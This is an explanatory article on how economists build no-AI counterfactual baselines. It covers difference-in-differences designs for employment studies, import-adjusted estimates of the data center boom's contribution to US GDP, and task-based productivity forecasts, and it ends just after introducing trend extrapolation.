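# Counterfactual baselines for measuring AI's economic effects

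## What "without AI" means in a measurement

A counterfactual baseline is an estimate of what would have happened to a person, a firm or an economy without one particular cause. Research on the economic effects of artificial intelligence (AI) depends on such baselines. Employment in an occupation may fall after employers adopt AI, and a country's output may rise, but either change could have happened anyway because of interest rates, the end of the pandemic or an existing trend. Researchers can observe only the economy with AI, so to attribute either change to AI, they have to estimate the path that employment or output would have followed without it. That path is the no-AI baseline.

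Statisticians express the problem with potential outcomes. Each unit (a worker, a firm, an occupation, a country) has two possible values of an outcome Y at a given date, one in a world with AI and one in a world without it. The effect of AI on that unit is the gap between them:

effect = Y(with AI) − Y(without AI)

For any unit that AI has reached, payroll records and national accounts contain only Y(with AI). More data of the same kind will not supply Y(without AI), so analysts have to estimate it using an assumption. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025), a guide to the most common way of estimating causal effects in the social sciences, discusses several candidates. Analysts can assume that, without AI, the affected units would have had the same outcomes as unaffected ones, in which case today's gap between the groups is the effect. Or they can assume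 that nothing else would have changed, and take the last value before AI as the baseline. A weaker assumption is that both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI, even if they started at different levels and conditions changed over time.

### Four economies without AI

"Without AI" has at least four meanings, and studies often conflate them. A researcher has to decide which one they mean before choosing an assumption.

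Taken literally, "without AI" describes an economy with no AI of any kind, not even the machine learning and machine vision systems that some companies ran well before chatbots. Goldschlag reports in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* that 3 to 6% of firms already used such technology in the 2018 and 2019 waves of the US Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey, so data from 2019 describe an economy with a little AI. Researchers who want the literal version mostly use models to calculate one economy with the technology and one without. The usual model compares two settled states, before the shock and after everyone has adjusted to it. This leaves out the unemployment and slow moves between jobs that happen in the middle, as del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI and jobs*.

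Many employment studies use a narrower baseline, an economy in which generative AI did not spread after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. This baseline still includes older AI, so researchers can use the years before 2022 and occupations that generative AI has barely touched as guides to it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, are unusually explicit about using less-exposed workers as the baseline. From payroll records for millions of US workers, they report that by June 2026 employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers. They call this figure descriptive rather than causal. It equals the effect of generative AI only if the peers show what would have happened to the exposed workers without it.

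Removing the data center boom means removing spending on AI rather than use of it. A construction crew earns money from a data center before anyone runs a model there, and an office can use AI even if its country has built no new data centers. This baseline needs a path for investment, imports and interest rates, including an assumption about what investors would otherwise have done with the money. If they would have built warehouses instead, removing the boom reduces output much less than if they would have left the money idle.

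Another baseline is a single firm without AI in a market where its rivals have it. Comparisons between adopting and non-adopting firms come closest to this case, and their result can differ in sign from the effect on the industry. Minton and Mulligan (2024), in *A Market Interpretation of Treatment Effects*, analyze a market in which many suppliers sell an identical product and some of them become more productive. The extra output lowers the price for every supplier, but the improved suppliers sell more than the rest and so take in more revenue. If all suppliers improve and buyers respond only weakly to lower prices, revenue falls. For example, if output rises by 10% and the price has to fall by 20% to sell it, each supplier takes in 12% less than before. A manager deciding whether to buy AI tools needs to know the gain over rivals, while a government forecasting the industry's revenue needs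 to know the loss. Studying only a handful of improved firms doesn't help the government, because the comparison still doesn't measure how far the price would fall if everyone improved.

### Exposure and adoption

Every comparison also needs a rule for deciding whom AI has affected. One measure is exposure, which is how much of an occupation's or industry's work AI could do or already does, whether or not a given employer uses it. One widely used score gives full weight to tasks that a language model alone could make at least twice as fast, and half weight to tasks that would also need extra software to reach that speed. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) reports average task-based scores for broad groups of US occupations, including 0.069 for construction and extraction and 0.741 for computer and mathematical work.

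A firm or worker has adopted AI if they actually use it, but measured adoption depends on how the question is worded. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking firms whether they used AI to produce goods and services and began asking whether they used it in any business function. Goldschlag reports that the share answering yes rose from 10% to 17%, so many firms would have moved from the comparison group to the affected group without changing what they did.

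Exposure to AI only partly matches observed adoption. *Beyond Exposure* (Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues, 2026) found that exposure alone accounts for 14% of the variation in adoption across occupations, while an index that also weighs AI's productivity and cost against workers' productivity and pay accounts for almost 60%. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of workers about what they use AI for, and likewise found that exposure scores explain only some of the pattern of use. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* reports, for instance, that several clerical occupations rank high on exposure but low on current use.

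Neither adoption nor exposure isolates the effect of AI. Firms choose whether to adopt, and a firm that was about to grow anyway may adopt sooner. Exposure avoids that problem because an occupation's score doesn't depend on employers' decisions to adopt. But exposed occupations also differ from others in ways unrelated to AI. Brookings lists over-hiring during the pandemic, suitability for remote work, tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers.

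### Comparing changes instead of levels

Because the groups differ to begin with, most of this research compares changes. Difference-in-differences is the change in an affected group minus the change in a comparison group over the same period. Baker and colleagues illustrate it with Medicaid, the US public health insurance program, which some states extended to more adults in 2014. Deaths per 100,000 adults rose by 3.7 that year in the states that expanded the program and by 6.3 in states that did not, which gives an estimate of −2.6. A before-and-after comparison of only the states that expanded Medicaid would have attributed the increase of 3.7 deaths per 100,000 adults to the expansion.

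The same data also give 0.1 if every county counts equally instead of every adult. Both numbers are valid, but −2.6 is for the average adult and 0.1 is for the average county. Researchers studying AI have to make the same choice between the average worker and the average firm or occupation.

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed equally without the cause under study. Anything that moves both groups by the same amount cancels out. This is useful for removing the effect of a shared recession, but it also removes the part of AI's effect that both groups share, which economists call the missing intercept. A related problem is spillover, where AI affects people or firms that the study counts as unaffected.

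In an invented example, one group of jobs is exposed to AI and another is not. Each group starts with 100 jobs and would grow to 103 without AI. With AI, the exposed group ends at 98, and the other ends at 105 because two of the displaced workers find jobs there.

| | Start | End without AI | End with AI | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed jobs | 100 | 103 | 98 | −5 |
| Other jobs | 100 | 103 | 105 | +2 |
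| All jobs | 200 | 206 | 203 | −3 |

A real analyst never sees the "end without AI" column. A before-and-after comparison of the exposed group gives 98 − 100 = −2, which is too small because it ignores the growth the group would have had without AI. An analyst who knows that the group was growing by 3 per period can project its trend to 103 and get 98 − 103 = −5, which is right for the exposed group but leaves out everyone else. Difference-in-differences gives (98 − 100) − (105 − 100) = −7.

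Parallel trends holds here, since both groups would have grown by 3 without AI, but −7 is still a wrong estimate of any effect AI had on employment. It double-counts each worker who moved, once as a loss in the exposed group and once as growth in the comparison group. The net effect on total employment is −3. Someone who looked only at the total would have seen it rise from 200 to 203 and might have concluded that AI eliminated no jobs.

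Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, separates two sources of this error. The first is that the comparison group no longer shows the trend that would have occurred without the treatment, as in the example. The second is that treated units also affect one another, as when laid-off programmers compete for the remaining programming jobs. Even an analyst who knew both the −5 and the −7 could not work out what would happen if AI reached the second group too. Minton and Mulligan prove more generally that the effect on the treated and the gap between treated and untreated are together not enough to determine the effect of treating the whole market.

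### How to test a baseline

Nobody can check a baseline against the economy it represents, but researchers can test the same method on cases where the answer is known or where AI could not be the cause.

A first check is whether the groups being compared were already drifting apart before AI. If they were, there is a pre-trend, and continued divergence afterwards is little evidence of an effect of AI. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026), a study of neighborhood wages, tested two designs for pre-trends. The first compared high- and low-exposure neighborhoods directly, and the test found no sign of a difference in earlier trends (p = 0.916). The second predicted each neighborhood's exposure from its 2018 mix of industries and the national growth of AI-related jobs. It failed the same kind of test (p = 0.004), so its estimate deserves much less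 weight. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a test on a short or noisy record may lack the statistical power to detect a real divergence, and groups that moved together until 2022 may have separated afterwards for some reason other than AI.

Placebo tests apply the method to a date or a group that AI could not have affected. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, measured how far young workers' employment in exposed US industries fell relative to other industries, and subtracted the same comparison for older workers. For the recent period they got −0.178 on a logarithmic scale, a relative fall of about 16%. They then ran the calculation on the 2001 and 2008–09 recessions and their aftermaths, which generative AI did not cause, and got −0.168 and −0.193. A gap of this size is therefore not enough by itself to show an effect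 of AI. The result does not rule out such an effect either, because in the earlier episodes exposed employment shrank for older workers as well, and the recent figure is outside the usual range for periods without a downturn.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use experienced workers in the same exposed occupations as a placebo group, and these workers show no comparable shortfall. This is evidence against any explanation that should have affected all ages equally, such as a slump in demand for software. It is weaker evidence against a general hiring freeze, which hurts beginners most whatever its cause. The comparison is also weaker if AI helps experienced workers.

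A credible estimate should also hold under a different start date. Difference-in-differences requires that nobody reacted to the cause before it officially began, and AI has no official start date. Models were improving before ChatGPT, and employers may hire according to what they expect AI to do next year. Frank and colleagues found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations started to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT and around the time that US interest rates began to climb. In their model, exposure has a large and highly significant association with unemployment risk after ChatGPT's launch, but the association is no longer significant once they allow exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates. Their measure comes from unemployment insurance claims, which miss many recent graduates, so this result is better evidence about people who lost jobs than about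 people who never got a first one.

The last requirement, and the hardest to meet, is a comparison group that AI has not affected. Parallel trends is most plausible between similar groups, such as two kinds of office work in the same city, but displaced workers and customers also move most easily between similar groups. A distant group, such as construction workers, is less exposed to spillovers but more likely to have followed a different trend even without AI. Minton and Mulligan suggest using several comparison groups at increasing economic distance from the affected one. If spillovers fade with distance, researchers can infer their size from how the estimate changes from one group to the next.

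## GDP growth with and without the data center boom

Comparison groups do little to help measure how the data center boom has affected gross domestic product (GDP), because the boom changes interest rates, prices and share values across the whole country. Most economists have instead started from the national accounts, in which government statisticians add up spending on everything the country produces. The economists pick out the kinds of spending that AI has probably increased and calculate how much of GDP growth came from them.

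Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, published a widely repeated calculation in September 2025. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports his finding that investment in information processing equipment and software made up 4% of US GDP but 92% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. Without those two categories, GDP would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1%. Slok (2026) made a similar calculation in November 2026 in *The Daily Spark*, a newsletter of the investment firm Apollo. He found that AI investment had added 1.3 percentage points to growth over the previous three quarters, about 65% of the total of roughly 2%.

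Furman warned against reading such figures as a description of the economy without AI. In an interview that autumn, transcribed in Buyside Digest's *Half Of U.S. Growth Is Just Data Centers & AI*, he called the 92% a mechanical accounting exercise and distinguished it from a counterfactual. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor of real estate, did make a counterfactual claim, telling Columbia Business School that "We'd basically be in a recession right now without data centers."

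### How 4% of GDP can be 92% of growth

A category's contribution to GDP growth is roughly its size multiplied by its own growth rate:

contribution ≈ share of GDP × growth rate of the category

A category that makes up 4% of GDP and grows at an annual rate of 36% adds about 1.4 percentage points to GDP growth, which is its share multiplied by its growth rate. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga of the Bank of Italy (2026), reports that investment in information processing equipment and software grew at an annual rate of 36% in the first quarter of 2025 and 20% in the second. Data center construction grew by about 40% in a year but added just 0.04 points because it makes up only 0.1% of GDP, according to Bivens in *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S*, a briefing for the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank.

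AI investment's contribution to GDP growth in percentage points is sound arithmetic, but dividing it by total growth is misleading because total growth is the sum of some categories that rose and others that fell. If AI investment adds 1 point, consumer spending adds 1.5 points and everything else subtracts 1.5 points, GDP grows by 1%. AI investment then "accounts for" 100% of growth and consumer spending for 150%. In the first quarter of 2025, US GDP shrank at an annual rate of 0.6% while AI investment was booming, so AI's share of growth for that quarter would be negative. A figure like 92% mostly reflects how weak the rest of the economy was on balance.

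Subtracting the investment's contribution from GDP growth gives growth without the boom only if US producers made all the equipment, companies would otherwise have bought no more computers and software than the year before, and everyone else would have behaved the same way. None of these assumptions is true, and the first is the easiest to correct.

### Subtracting imports

GDP measures production inside a country, but investment includes equipment made anywhere, so statisticians subtract imports. If a company spends $100 million on servers and $90 million of that pays for imported equipment, investment rises by $100 million, imports rise by $90 million and GDP rises by only $10 million. Subtracting imports removes the foreign output included in investment, such as chips made in Taiwan and servers assembled in Mexico, which would otherwise count as US output. It doesn't mean that imports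 reduce US output.

Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note by staff at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, make the correction for each quarter. They add up the contributions of software, computers, data centers and power facilities, and then include net exports of computers and parts, which are negative when imports rise faster than exports. The data that the Federal Reserve published with the note give the following contributions to annualized GDP growth, in percentage points:

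| Quarter | Software | Computers | Data centers and power | Trade in computers and parts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 Q1 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.08 | −0.49 | 0.50 |
| 2025 Q2 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.05 | −0.01 | 1.01 |
| 2025 Q3 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.42 |
| 2025 Q4 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.06 | −0.61 | 0.14 |
| 2026 Q1 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.06 | −0.45 | 0.73 |

In the first quarter of 2026, AI-related spending added 1.18 percentage points to GDP growth before subtracting imports and 0.73 points after. The economy grew at a rate of 2.1% that quarter, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*, so subtracting imports lowers AI-related spending's share of growth from 56% to 35%. At the end of 2025, subtracting imports reduced the contribution from 0.75 points to 0.14.

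Carpinelli and colleagues make the same correction with different categories. They find net contributions of about 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 points in the first three quarters of 2025, which they put at around 20% of growth on average. The Fed staff's figures for those quarters are 0.50, 1.01 and 0.42. Both sets of estimates use the same national accounts but differ by a factor of about two, which suggests that the results depend heavily on the choice of categories. The accounts have no separate line for AI, and the available categories include other spending. "Computers" includes ordinary office machines, and "power facilities" includes electrical works for factories unrelated to data centers.

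The import data are just as imprecise. They don't separate data center servers from student laptops, so Soto and colleagues scale the trade figures down by the share of capital goods in the country's combined trade in capital and consumer goods. They may also subtract too little for imports, because computer hardware is only about half of AI-related imports, according to research by Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed cited by Axios. The rest includes networking, electrical and cooling equipment. Carpinelli and colleagues point to errors in the opposite direction. Statisticians may record some AI servers as everyday business purchases, which don't count as investment, and may miss part of the income that US chip designers earn on hardware made abroad.

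Slok's 65% is a gross figure. He says the net boost is likely somewhat smaller, but it may be much smaller. Over the five quarters in the table, trade offset 36% of the gross contribution, and the same reduction would lower 65% to about 42%. The correction seems to be even larger for the third quarter of 2026. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that AI-related investment and AI-related imports made contributions of about equal size, which would leave a net contribution of almost zero.

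### What companies would have bought anyway

American companies were buying computers and software long before ChatGPT, so Bivens counts only the excess over a normal year. The categories he uses, which include research and development, added about 0.4 percentage points to GDP growth in an average year between 2007 and 2019, and 0.76 points in the first half of 2025. He attributes the difference to AI, which gives a contribution of about 0.35 points before subtracting imports.

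The choice of baseline years hardly matters for computer investment. According to Federal Reserve data, companies invested in computers at an annual rate of $144 billion in early 2021, $146 billion in the third quarter of 2023 and $384 billion in the first quarter of 2026. No plausible extension of the earlier trend reaches $384 billion.

Software makes up more than 60% of the net total in the table, with an average contribution of 0.35 points per quarter. In 2022, which was almost over when ChatGPT was released, its average contribution was 0.32 points, so an analyst who treats that year as normal would conclude that AI has added almost nothing to software investment. But the average was only 0.12 points in 2023 and 2024, so an analyst who uses those years as the baseline would attribute most of the recent figure to AI. The accounts can't be used to determine which baseline is right, because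 nobody knows whether software investment would have recovered from its slump without AI.

Soto and colleagues warn that baselines of this kind become less reliable over time. A trend drawn through the years before 2023 may be a reasonable guide to 2024, but by 2026 tariffs, interest rates and many other factors have also pushed spending away from its old path, and the method attributes the whole difference to AI.

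### What would have grown instead

Data centers compete with other projects for loans, electricians, memory chips and electricity. When Furman published the 92% figure, he suggested that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and that extra growth in other sectors might have made up for about half of the boom's contribution. He called this a very rough guess. In the interview, he also considered imports and consumers who spend more because their shares have risen. Taking all of this into account, he estimated that the boom was responsible for roughly half of growth.

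The interest rate channel starts when construction firms and equipment makers receive more orders and hire more people, who spend their wages. If the economy has few idle workers, prices start to rise faster. The Federal Reserve then keeps its interest rate higher than it otherwise would, mortgages and business loans cost more, and some families and firms put off building. In February 2026, Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, said that demand from AI investment could raise inflation temporarily unless monetary policy offset it (GlobeSt, 2026). By the autumn, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) had found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, another Federal Reserve staff paper, that prices for memory chips and other data center inputs, together with software prices, had risen enough to lift headline inflation.

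Investment outside the data center boom has been weak. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) reports that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Over the past year, spending on nonresidential construction other than data centers and power fell by 13% after adjusting for costs, and factory construction fell by 22%.

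But these declines might have happened without AI, so they don't measure crowding out. Bivens blames weak business investment on uncertainty about tariffs, deportations and the Fed's independence, and on a budget law that pushed up interest rates. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) says that data center investment pushes interest rates up, but that lower housing investment is offsetting this for now. If data centers caused the housing slump by making mortgages more expensive, more houses would have been built without the boom, and GDP would be only a little lower. If housing was weak for other reasons, little other spending would have replaced the data center investment, and the loss of GDP would be larger. Telling these cases apart requires an estimate of how much each kind of spending responds to interest rates.

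### Rerunning history in the Fed's model

Furman's article of November 2026 gives such estimates using FRB/US, the model that Federal Reserve staff have used for forecasting and policy analysis since 1996. The model has 284 equations covering households, businesses, government, trade and financial markets, and economists estimated about 60 of them from decades of data. Furman changes data center investment in the model and compares the resulting path of GDP with its path without the change.

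Spending on data centers, computers and communications equipment has reached about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year. Furman attributes only the part above its 2015–2022 trend to the boom. This extra spending started to appear in mid-2024 and grew to 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He assumes the rest would have been invested without the boom. He also assumes that 75% of the extra spending goes on imports, with shares of close to 90% for computers and 80% for communications equipment, but only about 10% for construction.

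In the model, Furman has the Fed follow an inertial policy rule, which means it changes its interest rate gradually in response to inflation and to the gap between actual output and what the economy can sustain. The boom raises both, so interest rates rise and spending on housing and other interest-sensitive items falls. Households and firms base their expectations on past patterns in economic data, so they don't, for instance, spend more today because they have seen what AI models can do and expect to be richer.

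By the third quarter of 2026, the data center boom on its own had raised GDP by about 0.3% and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage point. Adding the rise in share prices that came with it brings these effects to about 0.6% and 0.3 points.

Furman attributes the small size of the first figure almost entirely to imports, and a simple calculation supports this. If the extra spending is worth 1.3% of GDP and 75% of it goes to imports, about 0.33% of GDP goes to US producers, which is close to the model's estimate. The wages and profits from that work lead to further spending, while higher interest rates reduce spending elsewhere, and in this simulation the two effects nearly cancel.

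The simulation covers only the demand that the boom created. It leaves out any productivity benefit from the new equipment itself, as well as AI's effect on productivity, which Furman believes is starting to appear but is still small and debatable. These omissions matter because the data centers are already selling services. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a modern rack of AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install, rents for between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year and costs around $0.2 million a year to run. At full use, it would pay for itself in about a year. They conclude that yearly sales of AI services could soon be of the same order as the investment. Some of those sales, such as consumer subscriptions or computing rented by foreign companies, add to GDP directly. Sales to US businesses add to GDP only if they help those businesses produce more.

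### A higher level and a share of growth

In Furman's simulation, more than two years of extra investment left GDP 0.3% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than it would have been without the boom. The 92% is a share of growth over six months, so the two figures can't be compared directly. If GDP grew by 2% a year from mid-2024, or about 4.5% in total, 0.3% would be about 7% of that growth, and 0.6% would be about 13%.

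The Fed staff's contributions also need converting from growth rates to levels. They are annualized, meaning they show what a quarter's growth would amount to if it continued for a year, so a contribution of 0.73 points in one quarter raises the level of GDP by only about 0.18%. Over the five quarters in the table, the contributions raise the level of GDP by about 0.7% in total. Furman's simulated boom doesn't include software, and without software the Fed staff's total is less than 0.3%. The periods and baselines don't match exactly, but most of the gap between the headlines and Furman's result evidently comes from imports, the treatment of software and the confusion of levels with growth, and less of it comes from the more elaborate parts of the model.

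Investment adds to GDP growth only while it is rising, so growth forecasts depend on whether data center spending keeps rising or levels off. In one of Furman's scenarios, data center spending above trend stays at 1.6% of GDP, the rate it was on track to reach by the end of 2026. By the end of 2028, GDP would be about 0.45% higher than it would have been without the boom. After that, the boom would add nothing to growth, although GDP would remain higher. If spending instead kept rising by half a percent of GDP each year, GDP would be about 0.7% higher by the end of 2028.

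### How far the result depends on the assumptions

Furman calls FRB/US "just one model, not the definitive truth" and says a full answer should draw on several approaches. The most important assumption is the import share. If companies imported 75% of the extra equipment, as assumed, US producers would receive 0.33% of GDP. They would receive about 0.2% if the import share were 85%, and about 0.5% if it were 60%. Furman thinks the trade data point to a share above 75%, which would make the effect smaller than the baseline estimate.

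The assumed policy rule determines how much other spending would have replaced the data centers. Under Furman's rule, the Fed would have set lower interest rates without the boom, and builders would have put up some additional houses and offices. If the Fed has responded little to the boom, interest rates would have been about the same without it, less other spending would have replaced the data centers, and the boom has raised GDP by more than the simulation suggests. Slok argued in November 2026 that the Fed risked falling behind on inflation. If he is right, the rule may overstate the Fed's response, at least so far.

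The 0.6% is less certain than the 0.3%, because it also requires a no-AI baseline for the stock market. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's launch, according to Furman. Their value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half. Using the rest of the market as the comparison group could misstate AI's effect, because investors may also have marked up banks and retailers that they expect AI to make more profitable, and marked down companies that AI might put out of business. The seven companies might also have outperformed without AI, since they sell advertising, phones and much else.

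Bivens uses the standard estimate that an extra dollar of stock wealth raises consumer spending by about two cents. At that rate, and assuming imports and interest rates don't respond, it takes about $5 trillion of additional wealth to add 0.3% to GDP. If AI caused only half of that gain in wealth, it would account for only half of the extra spending. Bivens still agrees with Furman that share prices have so far supported the economy more than the investment itself has.

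FRB/US is also close to symmetric, so a bust lowers growth by about as much as the boom raised it. If data center investment fell back to trend and the AI stock gains disappeared, growth in the simulation would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after that, a slowdown well short of a recession. *U.S. would be growing more slowly without AI boom* (UH News, 2026) reports that University of Hawaii economists reached a similar conclusion, that growth would be slower without the boom but the country would not be in recession.

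An economy where the boom never happened differs from one where it happens and then collapses, because a collapse leaves debts behind. Bivens found in early 2026 that companies were still paying for most of the investment out of their profits, and he saw little sign of financial fragility. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) has since projected in *Financing the AI Buildout* that the capital spending of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet will exceed $800 billion in 2026 and, for the first time, surpass their combined operating cash flow. Leases, private loans and other outside financing are filling the gap. If those loans went bad, lenders might cut credit to borrowers who have nothing to do with AI, and GDP could fall by more than the boom had added.

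## Productivity estimates from task models and past trends

People who use AI at work may produce more with the same hours and equipment, an effect that Furman's simulation leaves out. Economists measure such gains using labor productivity, which is output per hour worked, and total factor productivity (TFP). TFP growth is the output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of labor, capital and other inputs. A firm that buys its staff faster computers will probably raise its labor productivity, but it raises TFP only if output grows by more than the computers' contribution.

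Researchers have built no-AI baselines for productivity in two ways. Some assume a path for productivity without AI, estimate AI's gain from evidence about individual tasks, and add it to that path. Others extend the productivity trend from the years before AI and attribute the gap between that trend and actual productivity to AI. A task model can produce a large gain even if actual productivity has not changed. A trend comparison can also produce a large gain when nobody uses AI, because it attributes the whole gap to AI.

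### Adding up savings on tasks

Most task-based estimates use a formula that the economist Daron Acemoglu published in 2024. It treats the economy as a collection of tasks, such as reviewing a contract or answering a customer's question:

TFP gain = share of tasks AI can affect × share of those where using AI pays × labor cost saving × labor's share of the cost

The formula is based on Hulten's theorem (1978). If contract review makes up 2% of GDP and AI lowers its cost by 10%, the economy can produce the same output with about 0.2% fewer resources, so TFP rises by about 0.2%. The formula's last term is there because AI saves labor but not the offices and equipment a task also uses. The theorem is an approximation that works best for small savings, and it assumes the economy already uses its resources efficiently.

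The formula gives only the gain, so a forecaster also has to assume what growth would have been without AI. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, explicitly assumes that without AI, TFP would grow by 1% a year and GDP by 2%. GDP would then be 12.7% higher in 2030 than in 2024. In the paper's most cautious scenario, GDP rises by 14.5% over the same period and ends 1.6% above the no-AI path.

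The assumed 2% has little effect on that 1.6%, but it matters a great deal when checking the forecast later. If the economy would have grown by 1.5% a year without AI, GDP without AI in 2030 would be about 3% below the assumed path, an error larger than the whole gain in the cautious scenario.

### Ten times the gain from the same formula

Acemoglu concluded that AI would raise TFP by about 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into the same formula and got 0.68 points a year. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out both groups of inputs next to the three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues:

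| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues: modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Saving per task | 27% | 40% | 0.30 (log) | 0.45 (log) | 0.80 (log) |
| Labor share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Total TFP gain | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.7% in 6 years | 3.1% in 6 years | 13.4% in 6 years |
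| Points per year | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 2.10 |

A log saving of 0.30 means that a task costs 26% less, or equivalently that the same resources produce 35% more.

The formula multiplies its inputs, so moderate disagreements about each one compound. Aghion and Bunel's first three inputs are 3.0, 2.2 and 1.5 times Acemoglu's, and together these differences account for nearly all of the tenfold gap.

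Almost half of the gap (on a logarithmic scale) comes from different estimates of the share of tasks that AI can affect. Acemoglu's 20% comes from a study that rated individual tasks by whether a language model could make them much faster. Aghion and Bunel take their 60% from a study that rated the abilities that jobs require. They also cite another study of tasks, which found 18.5% in advanced countries, so the estimate depends heavily on whether researchers rate tasks or abilities. Their 60% is a share of tasks, which they assume is similar to the share of GDP. It is also close to the 62% of US workers whom Korinek and colleagues classify as having cognitive occupations, so they are in effect assuming that AI can affect almost all office and professional work.

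The next input is the share of those tasks where AI is worth its cost. Both papers rely on a study that found US firms would save money by using computer vision for only 23% of the tasks it could do. Acemoglu keeps that share for the whole decade. Aghion and Bunel object that this amounts to assuming the cost of AI won't fall for ten years. They assume computing costs will keep falling by 22% a year, in which case the study projects a share of about 50%.

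Acemoglu estimates the saving per task by averaging the productivity gains from two experiments, 14% for customer service staff and 40% for analysts. He leaves out a third experiment, in which programmers gained 56%, because it tested a very narrow task. Aghion and Bunel include the programmers and, for customer service staff, use the gain of about 25% reached after a few months, which brings the average to 40%.

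Each of these choices is defensible, but the estimate depends heavily on them. Aghion and Bunel get 0.07 percentage points a year when they combine the lowest values they consider plausible, and 1.24 when they combine the highest.

They also make an estimate without using the formula. Labor productivity growth in Europe rose from 1.8% a year before the First World War to 3.1% in the 1920s, when factories reorganized around electric motors. In the United States it rose from 1.4% to 2.2% when digital technology spread after 1995. If AI has a similar effect, it will add between 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points to annual growth. This calculation attributes all of the acceleration in those years to electricity and computers, so it has the same weakness as attributing today's acceleration to AI. The estimates are also for labor productivity, which can rise by more than TFP.

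Readers who confuse TFP with GDP can misjudge AI's effect by a factor of two or more. In the "substantial" scenario of Korinek and colleagues, TFP is 3.1% above its no-AI path in 2030, but GDP is 8.3% above. GDP rises more mainly because firms respond to better AI by investing more, which makes the capital stock 13.8% larger.

### Inputs that are out of date

Acemoglu's paper and Aghion and Bunel's are forecasts from 2024, and some of their inputs are now out of date. The clearest example is the estimate that AI is profitable for 23% of tasks, which assumes constant costs. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make AI models three times as efficient every year. If AI companies passed all of these savings on to customers, the price of a given amount of AI work would fall by 67% a year. The fastest cost decline in the computer vision study was 50% a year, and even that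 made AI profitable for 80% of the tasks within ten years. Companies also have to pay people to fit AI into their work, and those costs may fall more slowly, so 80% could be too high, but it is no longer sensible to assume a constant 23%.

The estimates of savings per task are also old. They come from experiments published in 2023, in which people used much weaker models for help with short pieces of work. Models can now complete much longer software tasks. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI more than doubles productivity by 2030 on the tasks it performs.

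Acemoglu's 20% for affected tasks looks more reasonable, at least as a description of AI use so far. Korinek and colleagues estimate from late-2025 data on Anthropic's Claude models that AI affects 14% of the economy's tasks, weighted by working time. They call this conservative because it gives only half weight to cases where Claude assists a worker and no weight to rarely used tasks. Even for affected tasks, they assume that in mid-2026 people used AI only about 10% of the time. They put the gain at between 0.30 and 0.45 on the log scale. With a labor share of 60%, the formula then gives:

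0.60 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.30 ≈ 0.25%

The result is 0.38% at the upper end of the range for the gain. Spread evenly over the decade, Acemoglu's forecast implies a gain of about 0.14% in the two years to mid-2026, and Aghion and Bunel's implies about 1.4%. Based on the newer inputs, productivity gains from AI therefore appear to be ahead of Acemoglu's forecast and well behind Aghion and Bunel's. Adoption usually starts slowly and then speeds up, so being behind an even pace after two years is weak evidence about the total gain by the end of the decade.

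More recent forecasts still differ. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) adds up projections for 65 US industries and finds that AI could contribute up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade. The US Congressional Budget Office assumes about 0.1 points, according to the bank BMO.

The basic formula also leaves out new ideas that AI helps to discover. Aghion and Bunel think these could raise growth permanently, but they don't estimate the effect. Korinek and colleagues include it in their model. Even in their extreme scenario, AI raises the economy's stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, because physical work still slows research and discoveries take decades to build up. They think this is probably an underestimate, since their model omits some of the ways automated research could speed up AI itself.

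### Extending the old trend

Economists can use the task formula without looking at what has happened to productivity since AI arrived. Trend extrapolation starts from that record:

estimated effect = actual value − value projected from the years before AI

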